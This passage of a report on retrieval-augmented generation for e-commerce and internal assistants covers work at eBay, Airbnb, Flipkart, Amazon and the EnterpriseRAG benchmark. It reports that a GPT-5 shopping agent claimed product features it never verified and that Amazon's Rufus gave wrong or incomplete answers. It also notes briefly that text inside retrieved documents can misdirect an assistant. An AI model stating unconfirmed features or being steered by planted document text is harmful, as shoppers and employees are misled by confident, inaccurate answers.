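If a question needs both the refund period and the rule for loyalty members, and only the refund period is among the first five results, recall@5 is 50%. A simpler measure, hit@k, measures only whether at least one relevant passage is among the first k results, so this search would count as a success even though the assistant would miss half of the answer. A reranker cannot raise recall beyond what the first search found, because it only reorders those results.

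### What each change achieved at eBay

*Optimizing Retrieval-Augmented Generation for E-Commerce How-To Assistance* (Fuchs, Ekimov and colleagues, 2026) tests changes to the search behind an assistant that now answers support questions in eBay's mobile app. The assistant's knowledge base has 595 help pages for buyers and sellers. A language model wrote 2,645 questions from these pages, so the team knew which page each search should find.

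| Embedding model | How the team prepared the passages | Right page first | Right page in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model | Fixed length, 384 tokens | 51.6% | 78.8% |
| eBay's own model | Fixed length, 384 tokens | 52.7% | 79.1% |
| Open model | Cut at natural boundaries | 53.5% | 79.6% |
| Open model | Natural boundaries, plus titles, descriptions and keywords | 56.7% | 82.9% |
| eBay's own model | Natural boundaries, plus titles, descriptions and keywords | 55.1% | 79.1% |
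| eBay's own model | The same, but up to 1,024 tokens | 52.5% | 76.5% |

Changing the embedding model made little difference, even though eBay had trained its own on e-commerce data. Adding titles, descriptions and keywords to each passage helped the open model most, and the open model then did better than eBay's. eBay still used its own model in the final assistant. Differences of about a percentage point may be due to chance.

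Longer passages did worse, but this result needs some caution because the test counted any passage from the right page as correct, even if the answer was elsewhere on the page. A long passage therefore got no credit for containing more of the answer. Mukans and Barzdins cite a test by the chip company Nvidia in which page-long passages did best on average across five collections. The best length differed even among three collections of financial documents, so a company has to test a few lengths on its own questions.

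The largest gain came from changing the search query. Customers write short or vague messages, so eBay has a language model rewrite them before the search. In the most successful version, the model adds what the customer seems to want and an imagined answer. For "track my buying activity", the imagined answer might describe where to find past purchases and shipment details. The customer never sees this answer, which only needs to use the words that a help page would use.

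The team tested this on real conversations and used a judge model to label which passages were relevant, so the percentages are not comparable with those in the previous table.

| What the system searched for | Relevant passage first | Relevant passage in top five |
|---|---|---|
| A simplified question | 38.1% | 61.1% |
| The question and keywords | 38.4% | 59.6% |
| The question with added details | 40.6% | 67.6% |
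| The question and an imagined answer | 50.6% | 71.1% |
| The question, the customer's aim and an imagined answer | 57.1% | 73.3% |

Human reviewers judged that the assistant handled 87.4% of messages correctly when it searched with simplified questions, and 94.8% in the final version, which used the customer's aim and an imagined answer. The share of messages for which the search returned nothing useful fell from 9.8% to 1.8%. That drop is large enough to explain the whole improvement, but other changes to the final version's prompts may also have contributed.

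Ferrazzi and colleagues found that imagined answers greatly improved searches for evidence about factual claims but slightly worsened results on the finance and grammar collections. Imagined answers could also lead the search to an outdated page. If a company has cut its refund period from 30 days to 14, but the model imagines 30 days because many shops offer that, the search query will resemble last year's policy more closely than the new one.

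### Letting the model search again

In agentic search, the model can look at the results and decide what to do next. Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRAG*, describe a system from Microsoft that works like this:

1. The model receives the question and a description of its tools. It can search the company's files, find words inside one document, or open a document and read up to 1,800 lines at a time.
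2. It writes up to five search queries at once. For each, it gets up to ten results with a title, a file type and a short extract.
3. It opens a promising document or looks for particular words in it.
4. If something is missing, it searches again with new words. Otherwise it writes the answer and cites the documents.
5. After 15 rounds, it has to answer with what it has. If the text it has collected grows too long, it writes a summary and drops the documents it no longer needs.

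A member of the shop's loyalty programme might ask whether she can still return headphones after 20 days. A fixed search may find only the general 14-day rule. An AI agent can read in the policy that members have separate terms, search for those, and find the members' 30-day limit.

Suresh and colleagues tested the system on three public sets of questions. On difficult questions from online forums, the first document it chose was the right one far more often than with a single search by the same search engine, with Recall@1 rising from 8.4% to 49.6%. This comparison overstates the benefit of agentic search because the company's search engine was weak on these questions. The best embedding model is a fairer baseline, and it reached 27.8% with one search.

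The second set, which comes closest to customer support, has 200 questions about 6,221 help articles from the website builder Wix, with expert-written answers. The system scored 0.96 for factual accuracy, against 0.85 for the best fixed search. On another 200 Wix questions, the scores were 0.94 and 0.77, but the fixed systems in that test used older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which may account for part of the gap.

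The questions in the third set are about company financial reports that average 143 pages. The system answered 92% of them correctly. The same model reached 94% when the researchers gave it the right pages, so errors in the search lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points.

This accuracy required more tokens than a single search, 2.6 times as many for the forum questions and 7.8 times as many for the financial questions. Suresh and colleagues give no response times. The system was also weak on questions that needed many documents. When about seven documents were relevant, its first three results contained only 19% of them, while a perfect ranking could have reached roughly 40%. A question such as "Which of our products contain nickel?" may therefore get an incomplete list.

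### Airbnb's portable skill

*Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (Bako, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested agentic search on customer support at Airbnb. A "skill" here is a package of written instructions, small programs and documents that a general-purpose AI agent can use. Building the Airbnb skill took an engineer one or two days, and the team can change it by editing text instead of retraining a model.

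A language model read Airbnb's 2,881 internal support articles and wrote about 2,700 short guide pages. Each page describes the problem that a procedure solves and links to the articles behind it. If several articles each contain part of a procedure, one guide page brings them together. To handle a support case, an AI agent reads the case, runs about five searches over the guide pages, opens about six of the original articles and writes instructions for a support worker. It also copies out the sentences that support those instructions. A program rejects any quotation that doesn't appear in the cited article, much like the check at Bloomberg.

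The test used 132 real cases for which experienced support workers had already approved a set of instructions. A judge model compared the skill with a fixed procedure that used Airbnb's existing search service.

| Measure | Skill | Fixed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions as good as the approved ones | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| Quotations sufficient to work out the instructions | 83.3% | 59.8% |
| Typical time per case | about 90 seconds | about 74 seconds |

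Both systems did well on the instructions, though some of that success may reflect sensible general advice. They differed much more in the evidence they provided. Bako and colleagues regard the guide pages as their main contribution, but when the AI agent searched the original articles without them, its quotations were still sufficient in 78.0% of cases, which is not statistically significantly different from 83.3% with them. Most of the agent's advantage over the fixed procedure therefore seems to come from something else, perhaps its ability to search again when it finds a gap, but the two systems differed in too many ways to be sure.

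In the 22 cases where the skill's quotations were insufficient, the researchers found that the missing step was usually in none of the articles the AI agent had opened. Experienced workers knew the step, but typically nobody had written it down. As at IBM, the remedy is to write the missing text.

The skill takes 90 seconds per case, about ten times as long as the eight or nine seconds Airbnb's live assistant takes. The model spends nearly all of that time reading and writing, and searching takes only about one second. On Taobao, workers needed 36 seconds on average to identify a customer's problem, so a draft after 90 seconds would come too late to help with that. The skill suits cases that can wait, and at Airbnb a person reviews every one. Bako and colleagues do not report the cost per case.

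Agentic search does not always beat a well-built fixed system. Ferrazzi and colleagues compared the two on public collections and found that the AI agent was better at rewriting queries but worse than a reranker at choosing among the results. The agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens as the fixed system and took 1.5 times as long. It searched again in only 10% of cases, and about half the documents it then found were ones it had already found. Their agent could only search, while Microsoft's and Airbnb's could also open whole documents, which may partly explain the different results.

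### Choosing a method

Fixed retrieval is better for common questions that a single rule answers, such as how long a refund takes. One search usually finds the rule, so the customer gets a quick answer. Agentic search is worth the extra computation when the answer depends on several documents, when the question is vague, or when the first search fails. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives similar advice.

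A company can use both, as Microsoft does by sending simple questions to fixed retrieval and complex ones to the AI agent. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) gives figures for Adaptive-RAG, an earlier system with three routes that range from answering without a search to searching repeatedly. The routes took 0.35, 3.08 and 27.18 seconds and handled 9%, 53% and 38% of questions, respectively. The average was about 12 seconds, less than half the time of the slowest route. The saving is only worthwhile if the system rarely mistakes a hard question for an easy one.

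Another option is to skip the search and put whole documents into the prompt. Some current models accept about a million tokens, and eBay's 595 help pages come to roughly 590,000. But each prompt would then contain about 300 times as much text as five passages of 384 tokens. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* reports comparisons in which models that read everything did better by 3.6% to 13.1% on average, but cost much more. Whole documents make sense when the relevant material is short, or when a question concerns one contract whose clauses modify each other. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes a compromise in which the system searches first and reads full documents only when the passages are not enough.

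Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on the company's own examples, is a poor way to teach it facts. Sturm and colleagues compared it with RAG on BMW's car manuals and on tickets about vehicle faults. They counted the cost of people's time as well as computing. If a person checks each answer and looks up the wrong ones by hand, the expected cost per question is

G + V + H · (1 − S)

where G is the cost of running the system, V the cost of checking an answer, H the cost of finding the answer by hand, and S the share of answers that are correct. Sturm and colleagues set V at $0.10 and H at $1. If running costs are negligible, an assistant that is right 90% of the time costs $0.20 per question. One that is right 5% of the time costs $1.05, which is more than having no assistant. Their full formula also lets people run the system again after a wrong answer. On the fault tickets,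 an unadapted model cost $1.43 per question, and fine-tuned models were about as expensive. RAG cost the most to run but the least overall, because people had fewer errors to correct.

The study used older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and questions written by GPT-4o, so the exact costs are out of date. The main objection to fine-tuning still holds, which is that a company cannot easily remove an old refund rule from a model trained on it. Fine-tuning is more useful for changing the form of answers than for supplying facts. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o's answers about the manuals shrank from 166 tokens to 26. A company might fine-tune a model to get a consistent format or tone if written instructions don't achieve this, and still supply the facts through retrieval.

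### Enforcing access rights during the search

Suppose an employee asks an internal assistant, "How much do team leaders in logistics earn?" The best match may be a payroll spreadsheet that only human resources is allowed to open. If the search ignores access rights, rows from it go into the prompt, and the assistant may tell the employee what each team leader earns. An instruction to keep salaries confidential is weak protection, because the model already has the figures and may not always follow the instruction.

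The search must therefore consider only documents that this employee may open. It might then find the company's published pay scale, which the assistant can use to answer. If the search finds nothing suitable, the assistant says it cannot answer.

Some systems fetch the best passages first and remove the forbidden ones afterwards. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, cites a test in which this exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of queries. Removing passages afterwards can also leave the system with nothing to answer from. If payroll rows fill the first five places and are removed, the system misses the pay scale in sixth place, which the user is allowed to see. In another test that the survey cites, enforcing permissions inside the database cut leaks between customers' data from 0.2% to zero in 1,000 queries. Enforcement works only if the permissions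 on each document are correct, so a payroll file in a folder open to everyone remains a risk. To help the company find such mistakes, it can record who asked, which documents the system used and why it allowed or refused access, as *AGL-1* (2026) recommends.

The rule applies to everything that software makes from a document. A passage, a summary or a guide page that combines several articles needs access rights at least as strict as those of its sources. The rule also applies to everyone who will see the answer. If a human resources manager asks about salaries in a group chat, the assistant has to check the rights of everyone in the group, as *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues. The same paper warns that a fine-tuned model can reveal confidential training data to people who have no right to see it. No search filter can prevent that, because the information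 is in the model. Only people with access to all the training documents should be able to use such a model.

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that text inside retrieved documents can misdirect an assistant. A document is therefore not always safe to use, even if the employee is allowed to open it.

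## Answering questions on product pages

A single question on a product page can need several sources, whereas a returns policy is usually enough to answer a question about refunds. Suppose a shopper looking at headphones asks, "Do they have a microphone, are they comfortable with glasses, and can I get them by Friday?" The microphone is a fixed specification, so the answer should be in the product record. Comfort is a matter of opinion, and the best evidence is in other customers' reviews. Delivery by Friday depends on the shopper's address and current warehouse stock.

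| What the shopper asks about | Best source | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, ports, battery, ingredients | Product record | The seller left the field empty or filled it in wrongly |
| Price, stock, delivery date | The shop's live systems | The assistant uses an old copy |
| Intended use, contents of the box | Seller's title and description | The text is vague or exaggerated |
| Comfort, noise, durability | Customers' reviews | A few reviews stand in for all of them |

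Prices and stock levels change too often for an assistant to rely on a search index, which holds only a copy of the data. If a shop updates its index every night and cuts the price of a pair of headphones at noon, the assistant will quote the old price until that night's update. It should request the current price when the shopper asks, through an API (an interface that lets one program get data from another).

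The same problem arises when a company stores answers or retrieved passages to reuse for repeated questions. Gupta (2026), in *Safe and sufficient caching*, warns that stored material may come from documents that have since changed. A shop can reuse an answer about the weight of the headphones for weeks, but not one about their price.

Sellers write titles and descriptions to attract buyers, so a title may describe headphones as "waterproof" when the product record rates them IPX4, which only means that they survive splashes. As with policies and tickets, the company has to decide which source takes priority.

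Reviews need different treatment because there may be no single correct answer. Aduri (2026) argues in *Retrieval-augmented generation must move beyond factual grounding to represent diverse opinions* that RAG systems are wrongly designed as if there were one. Suppose 200 headphone reviewers mention glasses, and 120 find the headphones comfortable while 80 complain that they pinch. If the five top-ranked reviews in the search are all positive, the assistant may reply that customers find the headphones comfortable with glasses. The retrieved text supports this, but the shopper never learns that 40% of these reviewers disagreed. A better system sorts all the reviews by topic beforehand and gives the model the counts for each opinion.

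### Flipkart's system, step by step

Flipkart, a large Indian online marketplace, has an assistant for product questions that serves more than 5 million people a month. Tangarajan, Rajasekar and colleagues (2025), in *Contextually Aware E-Commerce Product Question Answering using RAG*, describe how it works and give the accuracy of most steps:

1. A language model rewrites the message so that it makes sense on its own. A shopper on the iPhone 13 page might ask about the battery and then write, "How about iPhone 14?" The model turns this into "What is the battery size of iPhone 14?" It rewrote 97.6% of messages correctly. The figure was 99.1% for first messages and 95.9% for later ones, which depend more on the conversation.
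2. The system identifies the product. It looks for the exact name in the conversation, then for similar names there and in the catalogue, and finally uses search services. The model that picks out the name was right in 90.0% of cases. It overlooked a product name in 6.4% and invented one in 0.75%.
3. A classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, decides what the shopper wants to know about, such as specifications, delivery or the warranty. Its first choice was right 93.2% of the time.
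4. The system calls the live data services for that category. Tangarajan and colleagues give no accuracy for this step.
5. These services often return more text than the question needs, so an embedding model ranks the pieces and the system keeps the best ones (15 for fashion products, for example). The answer was among them in 98.3% of tests.
6. A language model writes the answer from these pieces. Its prompt gives the product's title first, to keep out details of other products, then the facts, and only then the shopper's profile. If the facts are insufficient, the model should say that it does not know.

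Some questions fit several categories. The classifier gives each category a probability p, and the system uses entropy to measure how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ p · ln p

If three categories get probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.39, and the system fetches data only for the first. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three categories, and the system fetches data for all three.

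The classifier did much worse on two categories than its average accuracy would suggest. It recognized all the questions about returns and 99% of those about checkout, but only 47% of those about size and fit and 55% of those about variants, such as other colours or storage sizes. A question like "Is the medium available in blue?" concerns size, variants and stock at once, which may explain some of the confusion. The classifier probably put many of the missed questions under specifications, since 16% of the questions it put there belonged elsewhere. A shopper who asks whether a pair of shoes runs small may then get an answer based on the material and weight.

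An error in an early step affects all the later ones. If the system picks the iPhone 13 when the shopper means the iPhone 14, it can classify the question correctly, fetch the right kind of data and report the battery size accurately, but for the wrong phone. Suppose errors in different steps are independent and no later step corrects them. The share of questions for which the four measured steps before the answer all succeed is then

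0.976 × 0.900 × 0.932 × 0.983 ≈ 0.80

so one question in five goes wrong somewhere, although every step is right at least 90% of the time. The real figure may be better, because the system can match an approximate name or fetch data for several categories. Still, the calculation shows where improvement would help most. Raising product identification from 90% to 97% would increase the result from 80% to about 87%, while a perfect fifth step would add little more than one percentage point.

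Tangarajan and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed sequence of steps cannot go back and correct mistakes, and they plan to replace it with an AI agent that chooses its own steps. Meanwhile, naming the product in every answer is a simple precaution. If the answer is about the wrong product, opening with "The iPhone 13 has..." at least gives the shopper a chance to notice.

### Four possible outcomes

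Flipkart's team judges each response by whether the retrieved data were sufficient and whether the assistant answered or said that it did not know. The table shows the four possible outcomes for 100 invented questions.

| | Assistant answered | Assistant said it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Data sufficient | 76 (72 good, 4 bad) | 4 |
| Data insufficient | 5 | 15 |

A good answer is both correct and complete. The five answers without sufficient data all count as errors, even if one of them happens to be true. The main measures are then:

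precision = good answers / all answers given = 72 / (76 + 5) = 89%

recall = good answers / questions with sufficient data = 72 / (76 + 4) = 90%

hallucination rate = (bad answers + answers without sufficient data) / all questions = (4 + 5) / 100 = 9%

Precision indicates how far a shopper can trust an answer, and recall measures how often the assistant makes good use of the data it has. Recall@k measures only the search. Tangarajan and colleagues also define accuracy, which counts correct uses of "I don't know" as successes and here is (72 + 15) / 100, or 87%. These measures have to be read together, because an assistant that never answers has a hallucination rate of zero.

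The next table combines the paper's results for the answers with the share of each category that the classifier recognized.

| Question about | Recognized by classifier | Data at least partly sufficient | Precision | Recall | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 92.3% | 94.0% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 1.7% |
| Checkout | 99.4% | 85.9% | 98.0% | 99.5% | 1.3% |
| Delivery time | 99.7% | 92.4% | 96.6% | 98.4% | 3.1% |
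| Offers and discounts | 98.0% | 90.9% | 96.4% | 98.6% | 2.9% |
| Payment options | 99.4% | 95.9% | 96.5% | 97.6% | 3.4% |
| Product exchange | 97.0% | 79.4% | 91.3% | 92.9% | 6.9% |
| Specifications | 95.6% | 86.4% | 97.2% | 98.7% | 1.9% |
| Returns | 100.0% | 84.0% | 96.7% | 96.9% | 2.7% |
| Size and fit | 47.3% | 35.2% | 90.3% | 94.8% | 3.4% |
| Stock | 96.7% | 51.4% | 95.1% | 97.1% | 2.5% |
| Variants | 54.6% | 77.6% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 4.4% |
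| Warranty | 97.8% | 90.0% | 97.7% | 98.7% | 2.0% |

The hallucination rate for size and fit looks similar to the rate for payment options, but shoppers' experience is very different. The figures imply that out of 1,000 questions about size and fit, about 330 get a good answer, 35 get a bad one, and about 630 get a reply that the assistant does not know. Nearly one in ten of the answers it does give is therefore bad, and the hallucination rate stays low only because it answers so few of these questions. Accuracy, as the paper defines it, would be about 95%, even though only a third of shoppers get a useful answer.

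The classifier recognized 97% of stock questions, but the retrieved data were sufficient for only about half. A better language model would not help much here. Flipkart would have to find out whether the stock service lacks the information or the ranking step discards it.

Like LinkedIn's error rates, these results measure groundedness more than truth, because people and GPT-4 compared the answers with the retrieved data. The answers were also judged against the rewritten question, so if the first step turns a question about the iPhone 14 into one about the iPhone 13, a good answer about the iPhone 13 still counts as good. The models are old, and a company building such a system today would probably get better figures for several steps, but newer models still couldn't answer questions that depend on a size chart the seller never provided.

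### When the product record leaves something out

Tangarajan and colleagues give the rule that missing information does not mean a missing feature. Suppose a shopper asks whether a cereal bar contains peanuts, and the product record gives the flavour and weight but nothing about allergens. The assistant should not reply that the bar contains no peanuts, because the seller may have left the allergen field empty. It should say that the listing has no allergen information and tell the shopper to check the packaging or ask the manufacturer.

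Even a complete ingredient list without peanuts does not show that a bar is safe for somebody with a severe peanut allergy, because the factory may process peanuts on the same equipment. A reviewer's comment that "my son has a nut allergy and was fine" does not show this either, because it describes one child and one bar, perhaps made before the recipe changed.

Compatibility questions raise the same difficulty. If the record for a charger lists 12 laptops and the shopper's is not among them, the assistant should not rule the charger out, because the seller may have tested only those 12. It also should not say yes just because both devices have a USB-C port. A 30-watt charger fits the port of a laptop that needs 100 watts, but may not charge it while the laptop is running.

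A missing product detail sometimes means "no". If the shop's system lists every colour it sells a jacket in, and green is not listed, the shop does not sell the jacket in green. The model cannot infer from the data alone which lists are complete, so the company has to record this for each field. It also needs to store "unknown" separately from "no", because some databases save an unticked box as "no", which leaves no record of whether the seller ever answered the question.

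An assistant can also say that a product has a feature without confirming it. In *Shopping Companion*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave a GPT-5 agent 200 shopping tasks with real products from Lazada, a Southeast Asian shopping platform. The agent failed 69. The most common error, found in 27 of the failures, was stating product features that the agent had not confirmed in the product record, which the researchers call "Unverified Attributes". They used a language model to sort the failures, so the counts are approximate.

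In one case, a customer with a toddler and a cat wanted something to keep small lizards out of a ground-floor apartment. The agent found a product and opened its record, which listed only "With Lights, Portable, Eco-Friendly". It then recommended the product as an ultrasonic plug-in device that was "100% safe for humans and pets". Yu and colleagues concluded that the agent had inferred these features from the title in the search results. The device may be ultrasonic, but a title is weak evidence that it is safe for a child.

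GPT-5 is no longer among the best models, and newer ones may make this error less often. A company can also guard against it with ordinary code, much as Bloomberg's team did for quotations. For each feature it mentions, the model has to cite the supporting field and value in the product record, and the code removes any feature whose cited entry doesn't exist. This check would have removed the claim about pets. It would not catch a false entry in the record, so questions about allergies, medicines or electrical safety need a source that somebody has checked.

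### What chatbots do for sales

Retailers have measured sales more carefully than accuracy. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized experiments at one of the world's largest cross-border online retailers. Two of the researchers advised the retailer during the project, and a third worked there. In the main experiment, in September and October 2023, 44,614 customers asked questions before buying. About two-thirds, chosen at random, reached a chatbot built on a language model. The rest received the retailer's usual response to such questions, an automatic message that customer service was unavailable.

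The chatbot raised average spending per customer by 16.3%, from about $1.69 to $1.96. The share of customers who bought something (the conversion rate) rose by 21.7%, from 6.0% to 7.3%. Average spending per buyer did not change significantly. Fang and colleagues also compared customers who reached support workers with customers who had either the chatbot alone or a chatbot that passed unresolved questions to a person.

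| Comparison | Sales | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot against no service | +16.3% | +21.7% |
| Chatbot against support workers | +3.7% (not significant) | −1.0% (not significant) |
| Chatbot with hand-off against no service | +25.0% | +29.0% |
| Chatbot with hand-off against support workers | +11.5% (significant only at the 10% level) | +4.8% (not significant) |

The gain over no service mainly shows that customers buy more when they get a reply. It may also partly reflect customers who left because the automatic message annoyed them. For a company that already has people answering these questions, the comparison with support workers is more useful. It found no significant difference, but with a 95% margin of error, sales with the chatbot could be anywhere from 6% lower to 14% higher than with support workers.

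Fang and colleagues followed the orders for a year to see whether customers regretted them. The return rate was 2.1% higher in relative terms with the service than without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The share of ratings with four or five stars was 4.5% higher, which was significant only at the 10% level. The samples were small, with 3,076 buyers and 1,008 customers who left ratings, so a 10% rise in the return rate could easily have gone undetected.

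None of these outcomes shows whether the chatbot's answers were correct. The retailer did not share the conversations for privacy reasons, so the researchers could not check the answers. Suppose the chatbot wrongly told a shopper that a $27 charger would work with her laptop. The sale would count as a success, and she might keep the charger because sending it back abroad was too much trouble. If the chatbot wrongly told her that the charger would not work, she would buy nothing, and there would be no order to return or rate. Fang and colleagues also point out that a chatbot may increase sales by persuading shoppers as well as by giving them better information.

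### Amazon's Alexa for Shopping

Before Rufus became Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, shoppers had to click an icon to open it. The new assistant answers some queries by default in the ordinary search bar, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). People who did not ask for an assistant therefore see AI answers. Amazon says that more than 400 million people used the assistant in a year, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*.

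Rufus used listings, reviews, other shoppers' replies and information from the web, according to Amazon. For product trends, it retrieved text from publications such as *Good Housekeeping* and *Vogue*. Software sent each question to one of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's Nova models and a custom model based on store data, to balance ability, speed and quality. Amazon's sample questions include "Is this water bottle dishwasher safe?", which should be answerable from the product record, and "Has this item been on sale in the past 30 days?", which requires a price history. The assistant could show that history for 30 or 90 days.

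A price history can be more informative than an advertised discount. *Alexa pour vos Achats promet le meilleur prix* (2026), a test by the French website Le Recul, checked prices during Black Friday and found that Amazon had calculated the discounts on three of its own devices from the highest price ever recorded. An assistant that repeats such a discount gives a grounded answer but may mislead shoppers about how good the deal is.

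Amazon says that customers who use its assistant, Rufus, are over 60% more likely to buy something on that shopping trip. The assistant may not have caused the whole difference, since people who ask detailed questions about a blender are probably closer to buying one than people who are just browsing. Fortune (2025) reports that Amazon's estimate of $10 billion in sales from Rufus counts purchases over a seven-day period. Some of those customers would have bought the product anyway. The experiments by Fang and colleagues avoid this problem because they randomly assigned who got the chatbot.

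Independent evidence on accuracy is limited. In late 2024, Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's Shopping AI Is Confident and Wrong* reported that Rufus presented items as the cheapest when they were not and included other products when suggesting televisions. Amazon has since made many changes to the assistant, so this report is weak evidence of its accuracy today.

In summer 2026, a think tank led by Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, tested how Amazon's and Walmart's assistants handled "Made in USA" claims. The News International's *Alexa, Sparky can spot fake 'made in USA' claims* (2026) says that the assistants could often spot labels that did not match the facts. But Scripps News' *Report shows Amazon, Walmart shopping bots avoid data on products* (2026) says that they largely avoided giving data on such claims or replied that they could not access it. Amazon disputes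 the study's conclusions, according to News 12's *Columbia report questions how Amazon, Walmart AI shopping tools handle* (2026). The test does not show how often the assistants are right about other attributes, such as batteries, sizes or ingredients.

The most worrying evidence is an internal Amazon document that, according to Le Recul, Reuters published on November 13, 2026. The document said many of Rufus's answers were factually wrong or incomplete and that customers lacked the expertise to notice. The passage quoted in Le Recul gives no error rate and may describe an older version of the assistant. But if customers cannot recognize a wrong answer, a retailer cannot rely on their purchases and ratings to reveal it.

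## Answering employees' questions from engineering and other internal records

When a payment system fails at night, the engineer on call may ask an internal assistant, "How do I restart this service?" A shopper's question about a product usually has an obvious place for the answer, but the engineer's answer may be in any of several kinds of record:

- A wiki page explains how a system works or how a team does something. Many employees can usually edit it.
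- A runbook gives step-by-step instructions for operating a system, such as restarting it or restoring a backup.
- A ticket describes a fault or request and what people did about it.
- A code review contains a proposed change to a program and colleagues' comments on it.
- Chat messages and meeting transcripts contain discussions, including decisions that nobody wrote down anywhere else.

Internal records pile up for decades. *chATLAS* (Egan, Elliot and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for ATLAS, a physics experiment at CERN with about 6,000 members. The ATLAS wiki had more than 7,000 pages in 2010 and now has more than 35,000. Hundreds of contributors write these pages and maintain them unevenly. Some knowledge never reaches the wiki and is lost when students finish their degrees. Uber's *Genie* describes a similar problem. Answers were scattered across a wiki, an internal question-and-answer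 site and other places, so engineers kept asking the same questions in hundreds of chat channels.

Informal messages outnumber maintained documents because they take less work. An engineer who fixes a fault can tell colleagues in one line of chat. Adding the fix to a runbook takes longer, and someone then has to update the runbook whenever the system changes. In the simulated company of *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, chat makes up 56% of the documents, email 24% and the wiki 1%. These shares are the researchers' estimate of what is typical.

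Employees also use names that mean nothing outside the company. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant at the chip company NVIDIA that rewrote a question about the "RESS planning team" as one about the "Resource Planning team", although RESS stands for Real Estate & Site Services. A glossary helps only if each abbreviation has one meaning, and practitioners interviewed for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* said the same abbreviation could mean different things in different documents. One of them replaced embedding search with a knowledge graph, a database that stores which names refer to the same thing and how things are related.

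Near-duplicate documents are another difficulty. A company with 40 services may have 40 runbooks with the same headings and almost the same commands, so a search for restart instructions can return the runbook for the wrong service. *Reimagining Enterprise RAG for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an AI agent that analyses software faults and searches only the records of the service that failed. The agent's designers had used it on more than 100 real faults but had not finished measuring how often it finds the right rule.

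### A simulated company with half a million documents

Companies rarely publish their internal records, so *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* creates a fictional software company called Redwood Inference. Its 511,962 documents come from nine types of source: chat, email, two ticket systems, shared files, sales records, meeting transcripts, code reviews and a wiki.

The researchers and a language model first wrote a company overview, a list of major initiatives, a staff directory, a folder structure and instructions for what belongs in each folder. For the main projects, the model could read related documents while writing a new one, so a ticket and a meeting transcript could refer to the same decision. To reduce costs, it wrote most of the archive using only the overview, the initiatives, the folder instructions and the names of other files on the same topic. The researchers had to plan the topics in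 detail to prevent repetition. In a trial without such a plan, more than 40 of 100 documents had a near-duplicate.

They then made the archive messier. They moved 5% of the documents to random folders within the same source, and a language model moved another 3% to folders that were plausible but wrong. The model also added informal files, such as memes and hackathon notes. To create contradictions, it wrote near-copies of existing documents with certain facts changed. For example, a chat message might update a figure in a sales record. Some test questions depend on these pairs, and the assistant has to work out which document replaced the other.

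To compare the archive with real data, the researchers took 1,000 random documents and measured the cosine similarity between each one and its ten nearest neighbours. The average was 0.83 in both the simulated company and real records from Onyx, the company that built the test, but 0.69 in a collection of web pages. A higher figure means that documents are more like their nearest neighbours, which makes the right one harder to pick out. The simulation is less realistic across topic groups. Documents from different groups had an average similarity of 0.50 in the simulated company but 0.36 at Onyx, probably because the model was poor at writing convincing off-topic material.

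The researchers tested three ways of finding documents for 500 questions in ten categories. Keyword search (BM25) and embedding search each returned ten documents. An AI agent could search for words and open files for up to ten minutes. GPT-5.4 wrote and graded the answers in all three cases. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| What the question requires | Questions | Keyword search | Embedding search | AI agent |
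|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document with similar wording | 175 | 79.4% | 50.3% | 65.7% |
| One document with different wording | 125 | 44.8% | 32.8% | 42.4% |
| Distant parts of one long document | 40 | 85.0% | 57.5% | 75.0% |
| Several documents about one project | 40 | 60.0% | 52.5% | 37.5% |
| The one answer that meets every condition | 30 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Resolving a contradiction | 20 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
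| Every relevant document | 20 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| An informal or off-topic document | 20 | 85.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| An overview of the company | 10 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Recognizing that the answer is missing | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All questions | 500 | 68.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |

Keyword search did best overall. It even beat embedding search on questions written to avoid the documents' wording, where embeddings should have had the advantage. The researchers suggest that this is because embedding models learn mostly from public text, which contains few company codenames. Egan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. After they trained an embedding model further on ATLAS documents and added context to each passage, the right document came first more than twice as often for the most technical source. But the benchmark included only one embedding model and no search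 that combined keywords and embeddings, so its results are not a reason to give up embeddings.

On average, the AI agent's answers contained 61% of the required facts, compared with 56% for keyword search, but fewer of the agent's answers were correct. The agent also returned 2 irrelevant documents per question, compared with 9 for keyword search. None of the methods performed well on questions that required finding every relevant document, an average of 6.5 per question. An engineer who asks which services still use an old database may therefore get an incomplete list.

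Most of the categories are small. In a category of 20 questions, one answer changes the result by five percentage points. Even with the perfect score for recognizing missing answers, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%.

Grading is difficult too, because nobody can read half a million documents to confirm that a question has only one good source. The researchers therefore designed a scoring method that can correct the answer key:

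1. It combines the documents listed in the answer key with those that the tested system found.
2. A judge model classifies each document three times as required, relevant but unnecessary, or irrelevant.
3. A majority vote decides, and in unclear cases the original answer key stands.
4. If the set of required documents changes, a model rewrites the reference answer, and only then does the system get its score.

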